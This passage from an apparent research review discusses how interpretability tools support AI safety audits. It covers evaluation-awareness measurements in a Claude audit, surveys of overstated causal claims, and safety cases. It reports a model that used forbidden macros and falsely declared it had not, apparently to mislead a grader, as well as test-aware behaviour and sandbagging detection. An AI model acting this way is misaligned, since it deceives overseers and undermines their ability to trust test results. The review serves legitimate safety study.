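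Hidden aims remain the hard case for the pragmatic approach because a good benchmark needs known examples. Researchers have models in which they planted a hidden aim, but no collection of models known to have developed one on their own.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release included claims that someone could check independently and claims that nobody could.

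The occasional replies in the wrong language belonged to the first group. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian conversation, mentions of Russian began before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team therefore suspected faulty training data rather than the word, and later found the English prompts with untranslated replies.

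The autoencoder's descriptions did not need to be faithful for this use, because the data provided separate evidence. Finding the faulty data does not quite prove that it caused the problem. The most direct test would be to remove that data, retrain the model and count the replies in the wrong language.

The case in which the model ignored a tool's wrong arithmetic fell between the two groups. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. A separate causal method supported the descriptions' account of where 491 came from. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They had no comparable check on that interpretation.

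Evaluation awareness was harder still, because nobody can observe what the model believes about its situation. The team used seven tests of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, it obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's replies and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a language-model judge found signs of it in any description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. The rates below combine figures from the paper and Anthropic's announcement.

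| Source of the transcripts | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions during coding | 16% |
| Real coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

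Comparing tests with real use was the first of three manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. In the second, the team steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with testing, and signs of awareness rose or fell as expected on all six tests the team tried. In the third, the team had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

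Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction. A rate of 16% does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 16% of the time, and the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary. If every description had the same independent chance of showing awareness, 16% of transcripts would correspond to about 0.35% of descriptions, and sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate to about 50%. This problem does not affect comparisons between settings, because each used the same number of tokens. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom included that remark.

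The size of the gap is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Real coding work, where the rate was 4%, is a fairer comparison for the coding tests than ordinary chat. But that 4% comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking artificial-looking prompts would move in the same way as a belief about being tested. This objection matters less for the claim that the model will be safe in deployment. If the model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, tests exaggerate its safety whether or not it believes it is being tested. Tests are still a good guide if the model recognises every one but behaves no differently.

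An auditor therefore most needs to know whether the state changes the model's behaviour. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 addressed this more directly, since misbehaviour appeared when researchers suppressed the direction. But the edit might have caused this by weakening the model's restraint as a side effect. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

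Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors report what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and test claims about what it does by intervention before adding them to the audit's record. They also propose treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims that nobody can check. Separate reporting would take little effort and would make audits easier to read. The error rate is only a rough guide, since a decoder may be wrong about the text more or less often than it is about the model's computation.

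### How researchers word their claims

If developers rely on published research for safety claims, the wording of that research matters. Joshi and colleagues surveyed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and rated each one twice on Pearl's causal ladder, once for what its method could establish and once for what its wording suggested. For example, training a probe establishes an association, but they treated the wording "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim.

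Joshi and colleagues found that the wording was stronger than the method supported for 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, and two levels too strong for 12.4%. The average rate was 64% in papers on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, and 35% in applied papers. They single out the paper on Google's production probes as well worded. It reports how well the probes perform, which is all a flagging system needs, and makes no claim about what the model computes.

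The 53.5% figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, and people checked only 43 of the claims, from 12 papers, against the originals. When seven language models repeated the coding, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 gave 42% when it used a single fixed prompt. The coding rules also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues' own checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By that standard, many of the gaps in their survey would shrink or disappear. They warn against using the survey as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

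*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, reports a separate survey of 30 papers, none of which had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Between 19 and 26 of them, depending on how strictly one reads the survey's rules, used a performance measure in place of such assumptions. For example, a paper might report that disabling a component changed the output and treat this as proof that the component is the mechanism.

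The zero is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. A smaller survey of ten papers covered the main text and also found no dedicated section, but six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere. The two people who coded the 30 papers also agreed poorly about whether assumptions were disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu argue that the poor agreement supports their case because it shows that readers cannot tell what the papers assume. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

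Their proposed rule does not depend on these counts. A paper that makes a causal claim should:

1. state in the abstract whether the claim is about causes or only about association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them;
4. test each core assumption, show how the results would change without it, or name a finding that would count against it;
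5. discuss what would be left of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

Huang and colleagues suggest that legal liability influences a model's refusals. The rule would have required them to state the assumption that no confounder causes both the legal concept and the refusal, and either to test that assumption or to say what would count against it.

Lin and Liu say that researchers who regard interpretability as engineering, not causal science, can avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language. They respond to the worry that such sections would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should look for real tests, not just a completed form. That may be optimistic, but a safety team could use even a perfunctory list to see which assumptions to ask about.

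### Interpretability evidence in safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can draw on a model's internals in two different ways.

Prediction can support safety claims that rely on a monitor. For example, a safety argument that relies on probes to catch most requests for help with cyberattacks requires measured error rates on realistic traffic and a plan for the cases the probes miss, but not an account of how the model represents cyberattacks.

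The other is to use internals to question or support the results of behavioural tests. Anthropic's pre-release assessments from 2025 and 2026 contain several examples. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 showed that a misalignment rate of 0% could not be taken at face value, and the readings from Opus 4.6 raised the same doubt about tests in which the model had mentioned no suspicion. In the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader. Reading the script is enough to show that the declaration was false, but the claim about motive depends on the descriptions.

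In all three assessments, evidence from the models' internals made a safety argument more cautious. Using such evidence to make an argument more confident is harder, because a reading that shows nothing suspicious is reassuring only if the tool would probably have detected a problem. Some researchers hope to build stronger cases on decoders with a bottleneck, such as the one from Huang and colleagues. Such a case would still need evidence that the concepts in the decoder's list play the role in the model that their labels suggest.

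The laboratories themselves are cautious about these tools. Anthropic tries to confirm its autoencoder's findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. The autoencoder also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, which takes too much computation for large-scale monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless plan to include checks for unspoken evaluation awareness in future audits. Google DeepMind recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected things about a model, but prefers a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for.

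The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is concerned about whether oversight will keep working as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to map how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. According to the institute's announcement, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on all three. In December 2025, the institute also published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. When the organisers of such a game know which models are sandbagging, they can measure how often each method misses one, and an auditor needs that figure before treating a failure to detect sandbagging as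 evidence that a model isn't doing it.
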